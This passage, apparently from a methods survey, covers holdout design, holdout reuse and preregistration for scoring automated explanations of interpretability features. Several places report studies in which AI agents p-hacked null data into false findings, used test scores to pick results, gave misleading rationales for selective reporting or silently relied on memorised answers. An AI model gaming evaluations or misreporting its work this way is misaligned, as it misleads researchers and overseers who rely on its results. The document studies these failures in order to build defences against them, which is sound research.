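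Van der Ben and colleagues found that for a small model, Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, but only about 15% of the variance in individual scores came from stable differences between features. That share was 18% when the corpus stayed the same and only the random draw of ten active sequences changed. Each draw also led to a new explanation, so not all of this instability came from the test passages. Even so, a high score for one feature on ten active passages is weak evidence that its explanation is good.

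### Drawing new passages each round

Running the model on more text produces new activations, so for common features it's a good idea to draw new test passages each round instead of reserving a fixed set. If the program draws the passages after the explainer finishes an explanation, they can't have influenced that explanation, and its score is unbiased.

The loop still has to choose between explanations. If five equally good explanations are each tested on their own 50 passages, the highest of the five scores will be too high by about 0.057 × 1.16 = 0.066. The loop therefore needs to draw one more set of passages after making its final choice. This set serves as a sealed test set, and unlike a stored one, it can't be read by an agent before the choice is made.

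Using new passages can also raise the cost, because the loop has to rescore its current best explanation on each new set to compare explanations fairly. With eight candidates per round, the loop scores nine explanations instead of eight, but a loop that writes one candidate at a time does twice as much scoring. Chen cites estimates of $3,600 for simulation and $588 for detection to score 100,000 features once with a 70-billion-parameter model and 100 passages per feature. At those prices, 40 candidates per feature would cost about $144,000 by simulation or $24,000 by detection, before any rescoring.

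Rare features are harder to handle because they have few active passages to split. Van der Ben and colleagues searched 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens in each corpus. Of the 2,000 features they sampled from an SAE for the larger model Apertus-8B, only 264 activated above their threshold in any corpus, and only 130 had ten active sequences. Searching more text helps, and a single pass can collect passages for every feature. But a feature that activates 20 times in ten million tokens needs about 50 million tokens for every 100 new passages. SAGE and InterpAgent avoid the shortage by having a language model write the test sentences, but the distribution of those sentences may not match that of natural text.

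The new activations also have to be computed the same way as the old ones. Many models take input that starts with a special marker. When Chen recomputed activations for stored passages, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it. A loop that mixed activations computed with and without the marker would revise its explanations to fit a processing error.

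Fresh draws are also a poor fit for public benchmarks, which let people compare methods by giving each one the same test.

### Separate units for tuning and reporting

Splitting the passages into three sets protects an explanation's score from overfitting, but it doesn't fully protect claims about the method that produced the explanation. Teams usually try several combinations of prompts, scorers and round limits before choosing one. If they choose it using the same features they report results on, it may work better on those features than on others.

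How much this matters depends on the number of units and settings. If the difference in score between two equally good prompts has a standard deviation of 0.1 across features, the top-scoring of three such prompts would score about 0.004 too high when averaged over 200 features, and about 0.013 too high over 20. An automatic search through 50 prompts on 20 features would raise the error to 0.036, which is comparable to some of the gains papers report for refinement.

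The team should therefore also divide the units into a tuning group and a reporting group. It can use any passage from the tuning units, including as a worked example in the explainer's prompt. It then freezes the settings, runs the loop on the reporting units, and scores the resulting explanations once on those units' sealed passages. SAEs often contain several features that respond to nearly the same thing, and these should go in the same group. To claim that a method works on other layers or models, the team needs reporting units from them.

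A whole field can tune its methods on the same few cases. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) warn that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". Their benchmark, *MIB*, evaluates methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for some behaviour. Two of its four tasks are well studied, and they chose the other two because interpretability researchers had paid them little attention.

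### Private test sets

Each task in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has training data, a validation set for tuning and two test sets. Anyone can download the public test set for quick experiments. The organisers keep the private one, and researchers submit their results through a portal for scoring.

In one task, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives an apple to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". The private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test sets. A method that had adapted to particular names would do worse on it, so the private set tests for such adaptation as well as selection inflation.

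A similar benchmark for explanations could publish a list of features, keep some of their activations private, and accept one explanation per feature. If the model and SAE were public, the organisers would also have to keep the source documents private, because anyone could recompute the activations from them.

Even a private set can become less independent with repeated use, because each score a team sees can guide its next attempt. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the leaderboard for this community competition, built on MIB, remains open to new submissions. Organisers can reduce the risk by limiting submissions or adding noise to the scores.

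### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real feature, so a test can only compare predictions with activations. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND* by generating more than 2,000 functions whose rules they had written. Some of these functions imitate neurons by having a language model receive a word and return a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the word relates to a hidden concept.

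An agent based on GPT-4 tested a function for the concept "road transport" on words it chose. "Car" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13 and "boat" close to 0, and the agent concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. To grade a description like this, an evaluator model reads it and picks the word that fits from three options in each of ten trials, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

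On these imitation neurons, GPT-4 scored 56% when it had to find revealing words by itself and 89% when it described ten supplied words, two of which related to the concept. The score stayed at 89% when GPT-4 could also run experiments after seeing the supplied words. Agents have improved a lot since 2023, so these percentages are out of date. But an agent that starts with common words can miss a narrow concept, which is a good reason to keep a writing set even when the agent can run its own experiments.

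Because the researchers know each function's rule, they can also put test items where mistakes are likely. For example, one function returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. For functions with such exceptions, two of the ten test items come from the exceptional region. A random sample of natural text might contain no exceptions. In MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Rott Shaham says that agents often overlooked irregular regions like these, probably because they sampled too few inputs there.

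The grading can miss descriptions that are too broad, because the two wrong options usually come from unrelated subjects. For example, the description "vehicles" would probably pass a test that offered "bus", "Athena" and "skiing". Adding "boat" or "aeroplane" as an option would catch the mistake.

A team can generate new functions after freezing its method, which gives it fresh units as well as fresh data. Real features are messier than these functions, so a method that does well on the functions may still fail on real features. A bad result is more informative, since a loop that can't recover a simple rule is unlikely to do better with a real feature.

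### When the explainer has already read the answer

Researchers sometimes use published findings as the known answers. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, on six analyses from earlier papers. The agent described what each part of a model did, and GPT-5 matched its descriptions to the published ones. The results looked competitive with those of human experts.

When the researchers asked Claude about the best-known of these analyses, that of the "Mary and John" task, it recited the parts involved and their functions without running any experiments. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the analysis. The problem was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its own analysis, rarely used the original paper's terms, and didn't reproduce the findings perfectly. On another task, Claude could guess much of the published answer, though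 it hadn't obviously memorised it.

Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones to test whether the agent was using its evidence. Accuracy fell substantially once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory can't fully explain the agent's accuracy. Below that level accuracy barely changed, either because the agent used memory to make up for the scrambled data or because enough of the real pattern was still visible.

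The published answers can be wrong too. One paper described part of a model as attending to the previous word, but in 150 ordinary texts the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this correctly would lose points for disagreeing with the paper.

If an explainer reproduces a Neuronpedia label from its training data, a sealed test on new activations is still a fair test of that label, but the score no longer shows that the refinement loop can explain a feature nobody has labelled. If the scorer was trained on the test activations, even the individual explanation's score is suspect. Chen couldn't rule this out for a commercial scorer tested on OpenAI's neuron data, which have been public since 2023, so Chen also tested the scorer on newly computed activations.

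The best protection is to report results on features with no published explanations. van der Ben and colleagues trained the first SAEs for Apertus-8B, so no explainer could have been trained on descriptions of those features beforehand. A team that has to use well-known features can run the explainer a second time with the activations shuffled among the passages. If it still produces the published label, it probably didn't get the label from the activations.

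## Reusing a holdout with noise and limited feedback

A sealed test set gives one independent score, but a team may want a reliable score after every round, and benchmark organisers need one for every submission. Since about 2014, computer scientists have developed ways to reuse a holdout many times by adding noise to the scores or revealing less of them. A refinement loop with these methods would use an open set and a protected set. The explainer could read the passages, activations and mistakes in the open set, while a separate program kept the protected set and released only limited information about each explanation's score on it.

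### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics about a group of people without exposing any one person's data. It is a property of algorithms that use randomness. An algorithm A has it if replacing one example in the data barely changes the probability of any output. Formally, for any data sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any set O of outputs,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

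Smaller values of ε and δ mean that each example has less influence.

A loop that receives only differentially private scores from a protected set can't overfit much to that set.

1. Replace the sourdough passage with a new one from the same source and run the loop again. Each possible final explanation is about as likely as before.
2. The sourdough passage played no part in the second run, so for that run's explanation it is a fresh passage.
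3. The first run's explanation therefore can't be much more likely to work on the sourdough passage than on fresh text. Its chance is at most e^ε times as high, plus δ.
4. The same is true of every other passage in the set, so it is true of their average, which is the in-loop score.

If ε = 0.05, δ = 0 and the final explanations are right on 80% of fresh passages, their accuracy on the protected set averages at most 0.80 × e^0.05 = 84.1%. This bound applies only to the average over many runs, but Dwork and colleagues proved that the two accuracies are also likely to be close in any single run. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), a survey, summarizes the connection as "stable algorithms cannot overfit".

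The guarantee holds regardless of how the explainer works, because anything it produces from differentially private scores is also differentially private. The total privacy loss from repeated use is easy to track because the values of ε add up. Forty scores with ε = 0.00125 each give a total of 0.05.

The simplest way to make a score private is to add noise. Replacing one of n passages changes detection accuracy by at most 1/n, so noise with a typical size of 1/(nε) is enough for one score. For those forty scores, the noise would be about 8 points out of 100 with 10,000 passages, and 800 points with 100 passages. A tighter bound on the total privacy loss reduces the 8 points to about 5 if a small δ is allowed, but no similar refinement would make the noise small enough to be useful with 100 passages. If several passages come from each document, the noise must be larger still because it has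 to hide whole documents.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in their paper on holdout reuse, saves noise by revealing a protected score only when the open set is misleading. It starts with a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. For each explanation, it does the following:

1. Compute the explanation's accuracy on the open set and on the protected set.
2. Add noise to T and compare it with the difference between the two accuracies.
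3. If the difference is smaller, return the open-set accuracy. The explainer learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, return the protected-set accuracy plus noise, and reduce B by 1.
5. When B reaches 0, stop returning scores.

The number of explanations this method can check grows exponentially with the size of the protected set, as long as few of those explanations overfit the open set.

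Dwork and colleagues tested holdout reuse on 20,000 examples with 10,000 variables each and random labels, split evenly into a training set and a holdout. They kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least 0.01 in size in both. Their classifier predicted each label by a vote among the 500 of these variables with the strongest training correlations. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but the accuracy measured on the ordinary holdout was more than 63%.

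A short calculation gives the same 63%. By chance alone, a variable that passes the check has an average correlation of about 0.015 with the label on the holdout. Adding 500 of these correlations gives a mean of 7.6, and the sum for a single example has a standard deviation of √500 = 22.4. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive 63% of the time.

They then repeated the experiment using Thresholdout with T = 0.04 and noise of 0.01. A variable's correlations in the two sets rarely differ by more than 0.04, so the analyst mostly got the training values back and learned almost nothing about the holdout. The final classifier should do far better on the training set than on the holdout, so Thresholdout should return a noisy holdout score. Dwork and colleagues report that Thresholdout's estimate was valid, though it can be off by up to 0.04 when the two accuracies are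 within the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables really were weakly related to the label, and the procedure still found a good classifier.

### The Ladder

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed *The Ladder* for competition leaderboards, where only the best score so far matters. In terms of accuracy, it works like this:

1. Choose a step size η, such as 0.05.
2. Score each new submission on the protected set.
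3. If it beats the best released score by more than η, release its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, release the old best score again.

Most submissions therefore show only that the explanation was not clearly better. Suppose three of 40 explanations lead to a new score. Recording which three and their scores takes about 3 × (5.3 + 4.3) = 29 bits. Recording all 40 exact scores on 100 passages would take about 266 bits, which, by the description-length argument, allows far more overfitting.

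Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against an attack similar to the analyst's method of combining useless clues. The attacker submitted random guesses for 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score, then took a majority vote of the guesses that scored well. An ordinary leaderboard's scores became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce among that many random guesses. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder ranked the leading entries almost as Kaggle had.

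They offer a version for practical use that sets its own margin. A submission must beat the current best by at least one standard error of the difference between them. They describe this test as mainly heuristic, because it doesn't correct for the number of submissions or for what earlier feedback revealed.

A stricter version gives one bit per submission, which is whether it beat the best so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, prove a simple limit on its error. With k submissions in total, there are

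N = C(k − 1, j − 1)

possible sequences of feedback that end in the j-th improvement. If the total risk of failure is δ and the process stops after at most J improvements, then with probability at least 1 − δ every best-so-far submission has a true accuracy within

√[ln(2NJ/δ) / 2n]

of its measured one.

### Forty candidates, 100 or 10,000 passages

The table applies these results to a loop that tests 40 explanations by detection. The top row gives the average inflation, assuming the candidates are equally accurate but differ in correctness on a tenth of the passages. The other rows give limits on the error that hold with 95% confidence. All figures are in percentage points.

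| | 100 passages | 10,000 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ordinary score, expected inflation without feedback effects | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of 1 | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| Ladder with rounded scores, best step size | 70 | 15 |
| Ladder with one bit per candidate, first to seventh improvement | 17 to 32 | 1.7 to 3.2 |
| Sealed test set of the same size, used once | 14 | 1.4 |

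Thresholdout does worst because its proof has large constants. To keep the error below τ for m explanations with failure probability β, the theorem sets T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)), and here it requires about 16B/(στ) protected passages. For 40 explanations, β = 0.05 and B = 1, that comes to 12,400/τ². Keeping the error below 10 points would take 1.24 million passages. With 10,000 passages, τ would have to be 1.1, which is useless as an error bound because accuracy lies between 0 and 1.

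Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and in their own experiment they set the threshold to 4/√n and the noise to 1/√n instead. With 100 passages, that gives a threshold of 40 points and noise of 10 points. An explanation could then score 95% on the open set and 60% on the protected set, and Thresholdout would probably report 95%. Keeping the threshold at 4 points would soon use up the budget, because chance alone makes the two scores differ by more than that about half the time if both sets have 100 passages and the explanation is 80% accurate.

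With 10,000 passages in each set, the practical settings work but achieve little. Nearly all 40 explanations would receive their open-set score, with a possible error of about 4 points, whereas the best ordinary score would have been only about 0.5 points too high. Even the analyst who combined 40 useless clues and reached 69% on 100 passages would reach only 52% on 10,000.

The self-adjusting Ladder does better on small sets, though without a proof. Its margin would be about 3.2 points on 100 passages and 0.3 on 10,000. The score it releases is always within one margin of the highest score, so for equally good candidates the average inflation on 100 passages is between 1.7 and 4.8 points. Limiting feedback restricts how far later explanations can adapt to the protected set, but picking the best of 40 still favors candidates with lucky scores.

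One-bit feedback has the same problem. Among 40 equally good explanations tested in random order, about four will set a new record score, counting the first. A loop that reports the last record score should also report the limit. For a fourth improvement, the limit is 27 points on 100 passages and 2.7 points on 10,000.

### Limited feedback in language-model loops

Bertran and colleagues tested one-bit feedback with Claude-based research agents that trained models on eight data sets, each with at least 5,000 validation examples. On all eight, agents that received one bit per model did as well as or slightly better on a separate holdout than agents that received exact scores. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The guaranteed limits, calculated with a tighter formula than the one above, were 0.6 to 2.5 points.

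Withholding exact scores may therefore do a loop little harm, but giving it the examples is much riskier. When the researchers let agents read the validation data and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models did more than 10% better on validation than on the holdout.

REUSE, the method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), also reveals only decisions. A language model proposes several changes to a system, and its only feedback is which one, if any, REUSE accepted. REUSE accepts a change only if it passes a sign test on the examples where the old and new versions differ in correctness. It divides its total allowance for error among all the comparisons that could follow from any sequence of earlier decisions.

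The experiment ran 30 times on a classification task, with 200 rounds of up to eight changes and a protected set of 2,000 examples. A simple rule accepted whichever change scored best, provided it beat the current system. It accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which didn't help on 50,000 separate examples. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, all of which helped. But the final systems were almost equally good, with gains of 7.04 points for the simple rule and 7.02 for REUSE, so most of the false improvements probably did little harm. REUSE is more useful when someone wants to defend each change, such as every phrase added to an explanation.

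REUSE is too strict for a small set. With eight candidates in the first round, a total error allowance of 5% and half of that reserved for estimating the size of the gain, a revision passes the sign test only if its p-value is below 0.0008. Suppose that an explanation and its revision differ in correctness on 10 of 100 passages. Even if the revision is right on all ten, the p-value is 1/1,024, or about 0.00098, and REUSE rejects it. If they differ on 1,000 of 10,000 passages, the revision has to be right on about 550 of those 1,000, which is a gain of one percentage point in accuracy over the full set.

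*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a simpler practice, in which an agent system freezes a holdout at the start and releases only the holdout pass rate after each round. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. According to the paper, gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases, so the held-out gain is very uncertain. The other holdouts had only four to eight cases and, by the paper's own account, could reveal little beyond gross failure.

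The papers on *NeuronScope*, SAGE, InterpAgent and LINE don't describe using Thresholdout, the Ladder or any similar protection.

### When the score is a correlation

Detection accuracy suits these methods because replacing one of n passages changes it by at most 1/n. This maximum change is called the statistic's sensitivity, and it determines how much noise differential privacy requires. Pearson correlation, which simulation uses, can change by much more when one example is replaced.

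Suppose that predictions and activations are uncorrelated on 99 tokens, and that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now add one token on which both equal 30. The correlation becomes

(900 − 9) / (99 + 900 − 9) = 0.90.

A single token has made a useless explanation look excellent. Sparse features can easily produce such data because they are inactive on nearly every token and sometimes strongly active on one. Noise large enough to hide that token's effect would also hide any difference between explanations.

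Clipping (capping extreme values) reduces the problem. If both values are capped at 3, the extra token raises the correlation only to 0.08. But clipping alone doesn't limit the sensitivity. If all the other tokens have an activation and a prediction of exactly 0, one active token that the scorer predicts correctly still gives a correlation of 1, however low the cap.

The team also has to fix the means and standard deviations in advance, using the open set. The score can then be the average product of the standardised, clipped values. With caps at 3 standard deviations, each product lies between −9 and 9, so one example can change the average by at most 18/n. This limit requires 18 times as much noise as detection does. Clipping also changes what the score measures, since activations of 5 and 30 standard deviations count the same. The team should choose the cap before looking at the protected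 set, and should also report the ordinary correlation on a sealed set.

It may be easier to use a different score inside the loop. Detection and fuzzing scores are both averages of right and wrong answers. AUC also works for predictions on a continuous scale. Here it is the probability that an active passage gets a higher prediction than an inactive one. With 50 passages of each kind, replacing one with another of the same kind changes AUC by at most 0.02. Rank correlation can be unstable when most activations are tied at zero.

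Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is the correlation on the protected set below 0.6?" and limits how many answers can be yes. This one-bit feedback can be used with any score, whatever its sensitivity, because the limit on yes answers restricts the number of possible feedback sequences. However, each answer must be very reliable for an explanation chosen in advance. With 40 questions and at most three yes answers, the bound multiplies the chance of a misleading answer to the last question by up to 10,701, so keeping the result below 5% requires an initial chance below about 5 in a million. A correlation that depends on one or two huge activations won't meet that standard on 100 passages.

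*Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) offers a method for arbitrary real-valued statistics. The method splits the protected set into groups, computes the statistic on each, and returns a differentially private approximation of the median. An extreme activation can then distort only one group's correlation. Each group must be large enough for a meaningful correlation, so this might work with 10,000 passages but not with 100. *Typical Stability* (2016) gives guarantees for statistics that usually stay close to their expected value, even if rare data sets could change them greatly.

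### How many questions one data set can support

These methods have their largest advantage when there are very many questions. Let k be the number of questions and α the acceptable error in each answer. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the required number of examples grows as follows:

| Situation | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| All questions chosen in advance, exact averages | log k / α² |
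| Questions chosen after earlier answers, exact averages | k / α² |
| Questions chosen after earlier answers, differentially private averages | √k / α² |

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) proved the last rate, improving on an earlier √k / α^2.5, and extended it from averages to any statistic with sensitivity 1/n. With exact averages, asking 100 times as many questions requires about 100 times as much data in the worst case. With private averages, it requires only about 10 times as much.

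An efficient algorithm can't do much better in general. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) shows that no efficient algorithm can give accurate answers to slightly more than n³ adaptive questions about n examples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers the limit to about n², which nearly matches what private averages achieve. In both proofs, an analyst who knows the true distribution uses the answers to work out which examples are in the sample, then asks a question on which those examples are unrepresentative.

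The proofs assume that certain standard kinds of encryption are secure and that each example contains enough detail, which text easily does. They don't rule out success with an ordinary explainer, which isn't designed to reconstruct the data. They also concern a much larger scale than a typical loop, since n² is 10,000 for 100 passages and the loop has only 40 candidates. The real obstacles are the constants in the proofs and the small number of passages.

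Random subsampling can replace designed noise. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proves that answers reveal little about a data set if each one depends on a small random part of it and has few possible values. Suppose that a loop scores each of 40 explanations on 25 passages drawn at random from 10,000. By Blanc's theorem, the resulting 1,000 right-or-wrong answers reveal at most 4 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.4 natural-log units of information about the passages. A standard inequality then implies that the final explanation's score on all 10,000 passages is too high by at most √(0.4 / 20,000), or about 0.45 percentage points, on average. If the pool had only 100 passages, the same limit would be about 45 percentage points.

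But the team could get a better result by letting the loop use 1,000 of the passages without restriction and holding back the other 9,000 for the final score. Selection would not inflate that score, and its standard error would rise only from 0.40 to 0.42 points.

### When reuse beats a sealed set or fresh draws

A sealed set is usually better for a refinement loop because only the final explanation needs an accurate score. Earlier scores only need to be good enough to guide the search. For common features, fresh draws are better still, since running the model on more text adds information and is simpler than managing noise and feedback limits. For rare features, splitting 100 passages leaves two small sets, but this still works better than using noise to protect all 100.

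Reuse is the better choice when many scores must be accurate, the data set is large and nobody can easily extend it. A public benchmark for explanation methods could be such a case. Suppose that its organisers hold private activations for 10,000 features, give each method an average score between 0 and 1 across them, and expect 1,000 submissions. If each submission had its own features, it would get ten, and the guaranteed limit on its score's error would be 43 points. With a single one-bit Ladder for the whole competition, the limit would be 4.5 points for the seventh improvement. Most entrants would learn very little from one-bit feedback, so the organisers might prefer the version with rounded scores, despite its weaker guarantee.

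The organisers would also have to stop people from opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, because each account receives its own feedback. The same would apply to a team that ran eight explainers in parallel, gave each a separate Ladder on the same passages, and let them share their feedback.

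If the competition has a closing date, it is simpler to keep a second private set for the final ranking, as Kaggle does. The Ladder is more useful for a leaderboard that stays open indefinitely, because there is no final round in which to use a private set.

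## Fixing the analysis before the final test

A team that uses a sealed test set only once can still get a misleading result if it decides how to analyse the scores after seeing them. Suppose the final oven explanation does no better than the first one at detection. The team could switch to fuzzing, try a second scorer, or leave out passages that look ambiguous. Two scores, two scorers and two exclusion rules make eight analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, the chance of at least one such gain would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Analyses of the same passages tend to agree, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

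### Preregistration and registered reports

Other sciences try to prevent this with preregistration, in which researchers write down their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data. They deposit the plan in a public repository, which dates it and records any changes. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) rates depositing a plan this way as the weakest available route for controlling bias, because nobody reviews the plan and few journals require anyone to compare it with the finished paper. It rates registered reports as the strongest, because a journal reviews the methods before the study begins and commits to publishing the results however they turn out.

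Registered reports contain far fewer positive results (those that support the hypothesis) than ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison in psychology that found a proportion of positive results of 44% in registered reports and 96% in ordinary papers. Their own study left out registered reports and compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, but they didn't have a lower proportion of positive results or smaller effects.

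Neither comparison isolates the effect of planning. Negative results from ordinary studies often go unpublished, which probably explains part of the gap between 44% and 96%. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. Researchers also choose which studies to register. Binney and colleagues found that only one of 62 registered reports in the journal *Cortex* involved people with a neuropsychological condition, compared with nearly half of its ordinary articles. The preregistered studies in the matched comparison had all earned a prize or badge for preregistration, so they may not be typical.

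Parapsychology is a more informative case because most scientists believe that the effects it studies don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers on extrasensory perception and psychokinesis, found that 8.4% of tests in registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4% in other papers.

### When AI agents choose the analysis

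Experiments with AI agents avoid some of these problems, because researchers can give an agent data that they know contains no real effect. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) used simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. The researchers asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to explore. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

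When the researchers ran Luna's finished programs unchanged on new data, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. The programs were sound, and the false findings came from choosing among analyses on the same data. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run. This didn't solve the problem, because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

Gunsilius and colleagues offer a correction for unplanned analyses. They rerun the agent on random parts of the data and measure how much more often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable. The correction reduced false findings to about 5%, but it also reduced power. For a real effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment, the corrected test detected an effect in 50% of trials, while a test of employment specified in advance did so in 79%. Planning the analysis is therefore better than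 correcting it afterwards, if the plan names the right outcome.

Reading the final report is a poor way to detect selective analysis. In a study by Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and reported one. Agents given opposing beliefs started with nearly identical results, but their results diverged over the rounds and diverged further when they chose what to report. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the effect of the assigned beliefs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not with two newer models, so that finding may be out of date. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also describes different models reaching different but defensible conclusions from the same data, so the plan should name the analysing model.

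### A plan for one feature

A refinement loop needs two dated records. The team makes one before the loop starts, when it has no results to react to. It makes the other after the loop ends but before anyone opens the sealed set, because only then does the final explanation exist. For the oven feature, with invented details, they might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Before the loop** | |
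| Question | Does the final explanation classify passages better than the first one? |
| Sealed documents | A list of 2,000 documents that the loop can't access |
| Sealed passages | 150 active and 150 inactive, one per document, drawn by a named script |
| Scorer | Exact model version, prompt and settings |
| Primary score | Detection accuracy, with fuzzing as a secondary score |
| Smallest gain of interest | 5 percentage points |
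| Loop | Five rounds of eight candidates, with no early stopping; keep the highest in-loop accuracy, or the shorter explanation in a tie |
| Failures | Retry an unreadable answer once, then count it as wrong; if there are too few passages, report the feature as untested |
| Decision rule | Report a gain if the 95% interval is entirely above 0; rule out a useful gain if it is entirely below 5 points; otherwise report an inconclusive result |
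| **After the loop** | |
| First explanation | "Numbers in recipes" |
| Final explanation | "Oven temperatures in recipes" |
| Candidate log | All 41 explanations, with their scores |
| Seed for drawing passages | A public random number announced after the team deposits this record |

The team can keep the files private and deposit only their hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string that changes if anyone edits even one letter, so the team can later prove that it hasn't altered the file. An outside service needs to date the string, because the team can set any date on its own computer.

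Fixing the seed in this way stops the team from searching for a lucky sample. If the team tried 20 seeds, each giving 100 separate passages, and kept the best result, an explanation with 80% accuracy would score about 0.040 × 1.87 = 0.075 too high. Recording the seed doesn't prevent this if the team could try several first.

Suppose the final explanation is right and the first one wrong on 24 of the 300 sealed passages, and the reverse happens on 6. The gain is 18/300, or 6.0 points, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 9.5. Under the decision rule, the team reports a gain but can't claim it is at least 5 points. If the fuzzing score had improved by 12 points, the team could also report that as a secondary result.

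The rule for handling failed refinements matters more in a study of many features. Suppose refinement gains an average of 5 points on 180 features and returns nothing usable for another 20. Leaving out the failures gives an average gain of 5 points, while keeping the first explanation for those 20 features and counting their gain as zero gives 4.5.

### Logging every candidate

The log should record each explanation's text, the explanation it was revised from, the passages the scorer tested it on, and its score. It should include crashed runs and any trials with earlier prompts, because estimating how much selection inflated the final score requires a count of every attempt.

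*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) shows the value of such records with two systems that carry out machine-learning research. The researchers took five candidate projects and reversed their test scores, so that the project with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Before the change, one of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, selected that project 82% of the time and the one with the worst training and validation results 0% of the time. Afterwards, it selected the first project 32% of the time and the second 49%, which shows that it had been using the test scores to choose.

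An AI auditor that read only the finished papers detected this kind of selection with 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 70%, though it also flagged 27% of the projects without the problem. Current models would probably do better at both tasks, but no auditor can count candidates that nobody recorded.

The log should record what an agent does, because the reasons it gives may be unreliable. In another experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues, Luna tested six survey questions about welfare and described this as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then reported the question with "the clearest negative estimate". When the researchers reran Luna on parts of the data, it chose the same analysis in 16% of the runs where the result looked at least as strong as the original, and in 6% of the others.

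An agent with its own access to the scorer can run thousands of trials without logging them. At the price Chen cites for detection, scoring 1,000 explanations on 100 passages each would cost about $6. The safest arrangement is to route all requests through a program that logs them automatically. Unlogged trials on in-loop data don't bias the sealed score, but they make estimates of in-loop inflation too low. If the team ran unlogged trials on the sealed data, it could write the plan to fit a result it had already seen, which would make the plan worthless.

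### Chen's ranking test

Chen found that common scoring data contain cues that let a simple rule score well without using the explanation. Chen then asked whether these cues also change which features rank highest. Chen had one scorer's results for 49 features on stored passages, which contain a position cue, and on natural passages, which don't.

Before the analysis, Chen wrote down the criteria for concluding that the cue harmed the ranking. Scores on the stored passages had to correlate more strongly with the cue-only rule's scores than with scores on the natural passages, and the interval for the difference had to exclude zero. The correlations were 0.51 with the cue-only rule and 0.73 with the natural passages. The difference was −0.22, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.06, so Chen reported that the test had not shown harm.

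Without a planned rule, Chen could easily have presented the correlation of 0.51 (interval 0.23 to 0.72) as evidence that the cue distorts the ranking. Chen also noticed that the average score was lower on the natural passages, at 0.33 compared with 0.48, and labelled this comparison as added after the planned test.

Chen also discloses discarding a first version of the natural passages because the strongest activations fell too often near the two ends. The change was legitimate because Chen made it before scoring anything. Discarding the passages after seeing disappointing scores would have meant selecting data by its results.

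The test could also easily miss a moderate distortion. After getting the result, Chen tried the rule on artificial rankings that mixed the effect of the cue with the scores on natural passages, and it detected harm every time only when the cue had a weight of at least 0.7. Running this check before fixing the plan would have left time to add features or choose a more sensitive rule. Chen promises to release the preregistration and file hashes when the paper is published. Until then, readers have to trust Chen's account that the plan came before the result.

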